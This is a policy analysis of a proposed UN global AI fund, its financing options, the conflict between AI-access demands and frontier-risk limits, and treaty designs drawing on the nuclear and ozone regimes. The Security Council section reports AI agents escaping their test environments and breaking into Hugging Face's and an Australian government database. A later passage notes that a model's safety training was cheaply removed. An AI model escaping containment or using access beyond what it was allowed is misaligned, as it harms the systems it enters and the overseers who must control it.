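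The report sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 ("AI nascent") to 4 ("AI developers"). Countries in tier 0 have little computing power, unreliable electricity and few specialists. The fund would aim to move a group of them to tier 1 within two to four years by giving each a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. It would pay in stages as countries reached agreed milestones and close once it had met its goals.

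Milestones of this kind should be chosen carefully. The report notes approvingly that over 87 per cent of the graduates of a German training course for officials had "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. Strategies are easy to count, but they show little about whether a hospital can use AI. The number of working systems in clinics and schools would be a better measure.

Guterres then said he would soon begin consultations on establishing the fund, according to the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit he said his $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he promised recommendations "soon" and said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November the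 fund was still a proposal. No government or company seems to have publicly pledged money to it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

Other donors have been more active. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). In October the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were trying to move their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" from launch to delivery, according to UNDP (2026). The United Nations report cites such activity to argue for a global fund, because separate initiatives can duplicate one another and leave gaps. According to the report, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might still get nothing even if the $60 billion Africa AI Fund covered the whole continent.

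### Voluntary money or a levy?

The UN report suggests several ways to fill the fund. Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor spent the same sum on AI capacity. Companies could donate computing credits. A group of large technology platforms could also give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of such transactions a year at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2025, so the scheme would have to cover much more than these companies' own sales.

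The report stresses that this would be a donation, not a tax, but most of its precedents are compulsory. Telephone companies usually pay into universal service funds because the law requires it. Unitaid, a global health agency, has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from charges on airline tickets, mainly a French tax that passengers cannot decline. These precedents suggest that small charges raise reliable money when people have to pay them.

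The best evidence for voluntary finance is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That averages nearly $3 billion a year, almost exactly the AI fund's target. But the United States supplied about a third of the Global Fund's money, and computing power is unlikely to draw as much sympathy from donors as AIDS did. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing target for foreign aid.

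A treaty could combine the two approaches by letting each state choose its pledge and making that pledge binding. Vaccine bonds already work this way. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against them, and the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money immediately. An AI fund would gain a predictable income without states agreeing on a formula, but a government could still pledge almost nothing.

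Governments would have to choose what a compulsory levy taxes. Profits are the fairest base in theory, but AI developers can earn huge revenues and still make losses. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, would have companies commit in advance to share profits above a very high threshold, so it might pay nothing for years. Revenue is easier to measure, and the countries where customers live can tax it themselves. Investment appears in audited accounts, but only the countries where the companies or their data centres are located could easily collect a levy on it. A public body with enough initial funding could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

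### Who counts as a payer?

The campaign groups in Lean's report want AI to be governed by "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share a duty but those that are richer or more responsible for the problem must do more. The groups argue that the South supplies minerals, energy, water and badly paid data work for an industry it doesn't control, and that an unequal world economy holds back the South's digital development. They want global commitments to support AI infrastructure and models that the South runs itself.

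The principle that developed countries should do more comes from environmental law. The 1992 UN climate convention listed those countries in an annex and gave them extra obligations, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets only for countries on such a list. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no binding target, then became the world's largest emitter. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the principle but dropped the fixed lists.

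Drafters of an AI treaty would find responsibility harder to measure than climate negotiators did, because AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. An income test is possible, but it would require G77 members such as Uruguay and Barbados to pay. A test based on computing power would put nearly all of the burden on the United States and China. The UN's tiers would also require China to pay, and India would have to argue that its own models did not yet put it in the top tier.

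A numerical threshold for deciding which countries get special terms would probably last longer than a list of names. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Richer parties pay into its fund, broadly in proportion to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget. An AI treaty could exempt any state until its computing power per person passed a set level.

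Climate diplomacy has not extended binding duties to AI. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* from COP31, the 2026 climate summit in Türkiye, calls inclusive access to finance, data, computing capacity and skills "essential" for all countries to use AI for climate action, but states that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations".

Business groups prefer a different division of duties. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for public-private partnerships to be "at the centre" of efforts to spread AI. It recommends that governments improve energy supplies and networks, protect intellectual property and avoid fragmented rules, and it mentions neither a fund nor a levy. If written as treaty articles, most of these requests would bind the countries seeking investment rather than those it comes from.

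The companies have a point about scale, because moving 1 per cent of their planned 2026 spending to developing countries would provide more than twice the UN's target. But they would invest where they expected customers and reliable power. The United Nations report finds that countries in the two lowest tiers struggle to attract any private money. Partnerships could therefore help India or Kenya a lot but do very little for Chad.

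### A $3 billion fund in numbers

Suppose a treaty created a fund of $3 billion a year and split the cost according to the UN scale of assessments for 2025 to 2027. This would be more ambitious than the UN's one-off initial sum. The scale is based on national income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries.

| Payer | Share of the scale | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $660 million |
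| China | 20% | $600 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $208 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $171 million |
| Britain | 4.0% | $120 million |
| India | 1.1% | $33 million |
| A state at the minimum rate | 0.001% | $30,000 |

China would owe almost as much as the United States, which may partly explain its enthusiasm for voluntary cooperation. If the United States stayed out and the others covered its share, China's contribution would rise to about $770 million. The G77 would have to persuade China, its most powerful partner, before approaching the United States.

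A 0.5 per cent levy on the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would raise about $3.7 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of about $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies together spend the amount of the levy in less than two days.

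But American companies would pay all of it, more than five times what the American government would owe under the scale. Chinese companies would pay nothing unless the treaty covered them too. Congress would have to pass the tax. Some of the spending goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and companies could reduce what they owe by renting data centres instead of building them. If the investment boom ended, the fund's income would fall.

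The rental price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, varies widely by supplier and contract. At an assumed $3 an hour, $3 billion would keep about 114,000 chips running around the clock for a year, roughly three times the number India's public programme had assembled by October 2026. The levy would pay for about 141,000. At $6 an hour, both chip counts would halve.

The UN counts 92 member states as particularly vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million a year. A government that spent its whole share on computing could rent about 1,240 chips around the clock for a year, or 10.9 million chip-hours.

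With that, a country could easily adapt an existing open-weight model to its languages and run it as a public service. If each chip produced an average of 500 tokens a second, a rough assumption for a medium-sized model, the government could give about 11 million people ten short answers a day. It could also train its own model. Meta used about 7 million hours on the same type of chip to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, so the country could complete one such training run a year, with little chip time left to run the finished model.

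The country could not train a frontier model with its annual share. Meta's largest model of that year took about 31 million computing hours, nearly three times that share, and Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the most expensive training runs will cost $1 billion by 2027. At that price, the whole fund would pay for three runs. Renting computing time would also leave the country without chips of its own and exposed to new export controls by the supplier's government. A sensible ministry would probably spend about $10 million of its $33 million on computing, and the rest on teachers, electricity and recordings of its own languages.

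## Where would access demands and frontier-risk provisions conflict?

Access articles would spread AI more widely, while frontier-risk provisions would restrict who may build or release the most capable systems. The two would clash over open-weight models, chip exports, foreign inspections and the right to build frontier AI. If the restrictions applied only above a high threshold, they would barely affect most developing countries for several years, but the disputes over open-weight models and equal treatment would remain.

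In late 2026, some developing countries wanted stronger AI rules than either the United States or China did. The United States was the main opponent of binding limits, and China spoke of global rules without saying what its own companies would have to give up.

### The Security Council briefing

As president of the UN Security Council in September 2026, France called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed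 that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

France argued that AI gives more people the expertise to cause cyber, biological and chemical harm, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules under the UN and create a global mechanism to govern AI, according to Xinhua.

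The choice of forum matters to developing countries because the UN Security Council can bind every UN member and the General Assembly cannot. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. India and Pakistan objected to its fifteen members making law for everyone else. The G77 would probably raise the same objection to a Council resolution on frontier AI, and any of the five permanent members could veto one.

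The United States would probably oppose frontier-risk provisions. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any "drift toward global governance" and told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that international dialogue must rest on consensus.

China's counter-proposal focused more on sharing AI than on restraining it. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Most G77 members could endorse these measures, but the measures would not clearly stop a Chinese company from training or publishing a more dangerous model.

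The American company heads who briefed the Council asked for more than their government did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and fast reporting of incidents. Company heads risk little by asking for international rules while Washington is certain to refuse them, but these proposals are specific enough for another government to copy into a draft.

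### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. After President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. China's State Council announced the same two steps but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires either country to report one.

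In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel between the United States and China is looser. In mid-November, the two governments still had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

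The talks have since widened a little. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In September, according to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 19 November, he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The BigGo article does not list any guardrails, but it reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

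China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is more favorable to a treaty than anything American officials have said. It also implies that the two countries would set rules for the other 191 to apply.

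At home, the Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments that companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such audits could produce much of the evidence a treaty's inspectors would want. But the accord is between American companies and their president, so governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's cannot enforce it.

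All this weakens a bargain that G77 diplomats might hope to strike, in which they accept frontier-risk provisions in return for access. Washington has not asked for the provisions, so it has no reason yet to grant access in exchange. The clearest request for them in November came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who asked for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of verifying risks and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

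### What developing countries say about severe risk

In September 2026, 128 General Assembly speeches mentioned AI, raising control and accountability as well as equitable access. That total does not measure how many governments wanted limits on frontier AI, because a speech praising chatbots for farmers counts the same as one expressing fear of losing control of AI. The more specific statements suggest a rough division between small states that would accept limits and larger states that want freedom to build AI.

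Liberia, a member of the Security Council, is among the states more willing to accept frontier-risk provisions. Its ambassador told the September briefing that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, though he warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation. Eswatini has asked for enforceable frameworks, and Barbados wants the right to cut off a foreign model in an emergency; like Liberia, neither has a frontier developer to protect.

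Many developing countries have already asked for binding limits on military AI. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica in February 2023, and West African states did the same in Freetown in April 2024. Pakistan's defence minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI makes it easier to resort to force, citing autonomous munitions used in regional clashes, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. These governments evidently do not object to limits on principle, but they give up more by limiting a technology they hope to sell than by banning a weapon they do not own.

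India and Indonesia are more wary. Neither government has rejected safety rules, but both think rules introduced too early would slow development. Their worry has some basis. Estonia's ambassador, who co-chaired the UN's Geneva Dialogue, said developing countries fear that AI will advance so fast that they can never catch up (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

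Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" in the Council's 2025 debate. For governments that share this view, dependence on foreign AI is itself a security risk. A treaty that made frontier AI safer without spreading control of it more widely would address only part of their concern.

### Safety as the Global South's researchers define it

Researchers from developing countries have worked on AI safety, but mostly on dangers other than those the Council discussed. At India's AI summit in February 2026, they launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its founders as Digital Futures Lab and IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and International Innovation Corps.

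The network planned five projects for its first year, covering multilingual benchmarks, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods and tests of health information systems. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why language matters. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency.

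Testing for that mistake requires midwives and native speakers, while testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires virologists and a secure laboratory. The network has access to midwives and native speakers but little access to virologists. Its work would therefore support a treaty article on testing models in local languages but not, by itself, one on dangerous capabilities. The planned record of gender-related harms could contribute to an international incident database, which Bengio and Altman both want for more severe events.

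Speakers at the launch also complained about who decides what counts as safe. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that developing countries had been structurally excluded from safety discussions and that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". In his view, even Germany is excluded. Developing countries could therefore find unexpected allies in European governments, which also want a say over models they do not build.

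Abhishek Singh, who runs India's AI programme, accepted at the launch that frontier models pose risks. He argued that identifying these risks was not enough and that countries needed tools and benchmarks to deal with them. His position is more promising for a treaty than the AI summit declaration, which left out the word "risk".

### Open-weight models and containment

Publishing a model's parameters may be the most useful form of access for a poor country. A university can adapt the model to local languages, a hospital can run it without sending patient records abroad, and no foreign government can switch it off. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest. He has a commercial interest in open models. But the agents that broke into his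 company came from a developer that keeps its best models closed, and keeping them closed had not contained the agents.

The argument against releasing a model openly is that nobody can undo it. The developer of a closed model can block a customer who asks for help with a nerve agent, or fix a weakness found later. The developer of an open model can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2023 researchers undid most of this training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If an open model could give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, anyone with suitable hardware could use it for as long as copies survived.

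Developing countries might be among the first victims if open models are misused. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals disabled government systems. Attackers could use the same model against a large American bank and a small finance ministry with two security staff. The ministry could also use an open model to defend itself, which is the best counterargument, but it would need people to run the model and install the fixes. It is hard to judge whether open release would do more to help attackers or defenders in cyberattacks, but the case against release is stronger for biological weapons because a government cannot vaccinate its population as quickly as it can update software.

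The supply of open models may shrink even without a treaty. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models in July 2026, and the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Two months later, China's ambassador recommended open-source cooperation to the Security Council. The G77 would be unwise to assume that Chinese companies will always release their best models openly.

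### Chips and export controls

Export controls give a government some influence over who can train a frontier model, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. A data centre with 50,000 of them needs roughly 70 megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. If states ever agree to limit training, inspectors could start by counting chips, but free trade in chips would make that count unreliable. American prosecutors have already charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China through third countries such as Malaysia.

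Developing countries object that the controls are based on alliances rather than danger. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and Russia were largely shut out, and about 120 countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and even Switzerland, faced caps on large purchases. The Trump administration dropped the scheme in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but ministers planning data centres will remember how easily Washington drew up the list.

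A treaty could let states buy chips for civilian use if they reported where the chips were and did not resell them. The United States might accept this for Kenya, which has no plans to train a frontier model, but would still refuse it for China. Because the G77 negotiates jointly with China, it would find it hard to propose an article that denied chips only to China, yet getting the US Senate to ratify one that included China would be nearly impossible.

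The United States and China have not settled these questions between themselves either. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two countries' dialogue has to address. Developing countries want answers on the same subjects, so a US-China deal could settle much of a treaty's content before those countries could draft it.

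### Inspection and sovereignty

A limit on frontier AI would be worth little if states could not check that others were complying. Neither the United States nor China would restrict its companies based only on the other's promise to do the same. Countries without frontier developers need inspection at least as much, because they cannot test the models themselves and would otherwise have to rely on the companies' claims. For Barbados, an inspector's report might be the only independent evidence that a model running its hospitals can be trusted.

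Inspectors can abuse their access. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. Data centres hold tax records, medical files and commercial secrets as well as AI models, so a government could reasonably fear that AI inspections would also be used for spying. Nuclear inspection has also been unequal. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites across the developing world, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and on only some of their facilities. An Indian diplomat would want to know whether AI inspectors would visit American data centres as often as Indian ones.

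India's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections suggests that equal treatment matters more to it than keeping foreign inspectors out. Technical limits on what inspectors see could also make inspections more acceptable. Inspectors might count chips, measure electricity use and examine records of large training runs without reading anyone's files. Such methods are still immature, and a state that hosts foreign companies' servers would need those companies to cooperate.

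Support for some form of checking extends beyond Western governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for China's World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate verification so that they can compare safety commitments and track them over time. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, although the report does not represent the position of their companies or any government. Its findings also suggest that inspection is far from normal practice, as fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

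### A permanent divide

If only a few organisations build frontier AI, governments have fewer laboratories to watch and a better chance of slowing a race. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more states might have them by the mid-1970s, and more than sixty years later nine states have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair, but most people, including those in countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, are probably safer because of it.

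A treaty that let only some states build frontier AI would be much harder to accept than one that did the same for nuclear weapons, because a country without nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy. A country barred from frontier AI might have to rent the systems that run its banks, write its software and design its medicines, at whatever price the permitted states chose. Those states would also have little reason to end an arrangement that suited them. India refused two nuclear treaties for much the same reason. Its objection would carry more weight for AI, since the loss would be economic as well as military.

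The extent of the conflict would depend largely on whether newcomers could qualify to build frontier models. Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI at the Security Council briefing. Under such a system, a company in Lagos could in principle earn a licence by passing the same tests as OpenAI. A cap that blocked only new models would shut that company out. A cap that also required leading companies to withdraw existing models above it would be fairer, but American and Chinese companies would resist it fiercely.

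Even a licence could exclude newcomers in practice. If the safety tests for one frontier model cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay, but the sum would exceed a poor state's annual share of a $3 billion AI fund. Affordable testing might therefore matter as much to an aspiring developer as access to chips.

### What a high threshold would change

Lawmakers often set AI thresholds by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and a 2025 California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Thresholds can instead be based on capability, such as whether a model can give a novice working help with a biological weapon. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by capability and set no fixed figure for compute.

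A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt almost everyone who depends on access articles. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model of 2024. At the same efficiency, a poor state that spent its whole $33 million share of the fund on computing could buy about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

India's computing capacity is closer to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations than its existing models are. The 38,000 chips in its public programme could perform that many operations in about three months if they were all as fast as Meta's and worked on a single model. This would be difficult in practice because the chips are spread among many providers and users. But an Indian government that wanted a frontier model could plausibly cross the threshold within a few years, and so could the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are helping to build a very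 large data centre campus. These two countries have more reason than other developing countries to examine the details of frontier-risk provisions.

| Conflict | What a high threshold settles | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Universities and start-ups can publish and adapt almost all their models | Whether companies may publish the most capable models |
| Chip access | Most states can buy thousands of chips without threatening a training limit | American controls on China, and very large sites in India and the Gulf |
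| Inspection | Inspectors have little reason to visit most developing countries | American and Chinese consent, and proof that other large sites stay below the line |
| Permanent divide | Few newcomers face duties at first | Whether a newcomer that reaches the line may cross it |

Exempting states below a threshold narrows the dispute over chips the most. Kenya's request for 2,000 chips does not threaten anybody, and a threshold gives Washington a reason to approve it. The dispute over inspection also narrows, but less than it might seem, because a state must still show that it qualifies for the exemption. Any country with a data centre large enough for a frontier training run would have to declare it and allow inspection.

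Open-weight release remains difficult because the disputed models are those above the risk threshold. Today's strongest closed model may have an open equivalent within about a year, so regulators would repeatedly have to decide whether to allow publication. If they allowed it, they could no longer contain the model. If they refused, developing countries could still use the model through a supplier, but would lose the independence that made open models attractive. Delaying release while defenders prepare would help more with software flaws than with biological weapons.

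A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. The estimate is uncertain, but at that rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. The poor state could then train such a model with its $33 million share.

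Treaty parties would have to lower the computing threshold or rely on capability tests. Either way, rules that at first covered a handful of American and Chinese companies would reach developers in India, Brazil and eventually much smaller countries. A government that signed because it was exempt could have its own start-ups inspected before the end of the decade.

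## Could one agreement hold both, and how would it be built?

One agreement could cover both access to AI and frontier risk. The ozone treaty combined money for developing countries with limits on harmful products, and it worked. For AI, the best design is probably a framework convention with one protocol on access, another on safety, and a clause linking them. But no design can by itself give the United States and China a reason to pay, and most developing countries have little that those two powers urgently need.

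### Four designs

The designs differ mainly in how closely they tie access to safety.

| Design | Likely drafters | Who could block it | If states accept only one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single package treaty | A UN committee, with the G77 leading on access and states with testing institutes leading on safety | Any frontier state, by refusing to ratify | No state can do this, but payers may reject the whole treaty |
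| Framework convention with two protocols | The same committee, then a separate group for each protocol | Hardly anyone at first; later, payers on access and frontier states on safety | One protocol operates alone, unless a clause links them |
| Two parallel treaties | The G77 on access; the United States, China and a few others on safety | The main payers or the frontier states, each in their own treaty | Each treaty stands or falls alone |
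| Access club | The states that supply chips and models | The suppliers | A member that drops its safety duties loses access |

Under a single package treaty, a state would have to accept every article or stay out. Negotiators built the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention this way. A package lets delegates trade unrelated demands until negotiations end, so Kenya could accept inspections of its data centres in exchange for training money. But a package is vulnerable at ratification. In the United States, 34 senators can stop a treaty, so those who opposed the training money could join those who opposed the inspections to block it.

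The drafters would also have to decide which states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 states, including enough rich countries to account for 55 per cent of all rich countries' emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it entered into force more than seven years after its adoption. A similar rule for AI might require ratification by states with half of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Most of that power is in the United States, so the treaty could not take effect without American ratification.

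A package can also bind its parties much more tightly on safety than on benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty text, obliges parties to join a hotline and report evidence of dangerous AI development, but each party only "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute benefits globally. Other governments could catch a party hiding a dangerous training run, but attending meetings could be enough to satisfy the benefits article. G77 lawyers would ask for that article to specify a sum and a date.

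A framework convention would start with few duties and leave the more demanding ones to two protocols, one on access and one on safety. The ozone regime began this way in 1985 and adopted its first binding limits two years later. Few governments would block an AI convention that required almost nothing of them, so the main dispute would be over the protocols. The access protocol could attract ninety recipients and no funders, while the safety protocol could attract countries like Norway and Barbados but none with a frontier developer. A linking clause could prevent this by requiring each state to join both protocols and delaying both until enough states had done so. However, if one protocol failed, the other would be held up too.

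Two parallel treaties would let governments negotiate each subject at its own pace. In 1952 the UN General Assembly split a planned human rights covenant into one on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights, and it adopted both in 1966. The United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant, and China only the economic one. AI treaties could easily divide countries the same way, with developing countries in the access treaty and a few rich ones in the safety treaty. But separate treaties do keep the harder text from delaying the easier one. The World Health Organization's amended health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, as WHO reports, although governments had not finished the pandemic agreement they negotiated alongside them.

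A club would give access only to states that accept safety duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that certifies whether states meet AI safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The review argues that if the United States and China adopted a similar plan, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign.

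This design is the easiest to enforce but the hardest for developing countries to influence. Suppliers would write the rules, and a government that needed chips would have to accept them. The two powers might also form rival clubs, perhaps starting from Pax Silica and WAICO. Each club would then have a reason to relax its safety duties to win members.

### The nuclear bargain: a promise without numbers

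The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines obligations and benefits in one agreement. States agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

Supplier states have kept part of that promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps about 150 countries use nuclear techniques in areas such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its main fund for this work aims to raise roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions, or about €600,000 per country. India and Pakistan also receive help, though neither joined the treaty, so the help is not really a reward for forgoing nuclear weapons.

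Far fewer developing countries got nuclear power. South Africa is the only African state with an operating nuclear power station. Suppliers are only partly to blame, since a reactor costs billions of dollars and many national grids are too small for one.

Suppliers have been most reluctant to share technology that can also make bomb material. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, they formed a group to coordinate export rules, which call for restraint in selling equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Iran insists that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States disagrees. The suppliers' 2008 exemption gave India, which is outside the treaty, better access to nuclear trade than some treaty members have.

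Article IV therefore delivered a good deal in medicine and farming, less in electricity and very little in sensitive fuel technology. It specifies no funding amount, deadline or complaints procedure. A state that felt cheated could leave the treaty on three months' notice, but it would alarm its neighbours and lose much of its nuclear trade.

An AI treaty with similar wording would probably produce training courses and cheap chatbots, while suppliers withheld advanced chips and the parameters of the best models on security grounds. Some of those refusals would be justified. The access half of the treaty would need an agreed list of what suppliers may withhold and an independent panel to hear appeals.

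### The ozone bargain: a fund and longer deadlines

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. China and India initially stayed out. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, which could have cancelled out much of the reduction in CFCs elsewhere.

In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with $80 million more available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

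Developed countries finance the fund but do not control it. Its board has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). Donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, and by June 2026 the board had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The projects trained technicians and customs officers and set up national offices to run the controls.

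Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing and using CFCs, while rich countries had to stop by 1996, with small exceptions. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, substitute chemicals that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. It also set different deadlines among developing countries. Most had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while a group of hot countries including India, Pakistan and the Gulf states has until 2028. An AI treaty could likewise give Chad a later deadline than the United Arab Emirates.

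The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Its *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that developing countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

Donors have become less generous, however. In 2023 they agreed on a three-year budget of just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The other $335 million was left over from earlier budgets, so the fund had also been slow to spend what it had. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reports. Many delegates said the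 total did not reflect their countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

Three features of the ozone treaty would be worth copying. Its text links the two halves, stating that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". It restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so it is partly a club. Recipient countries have half the seats on the board.

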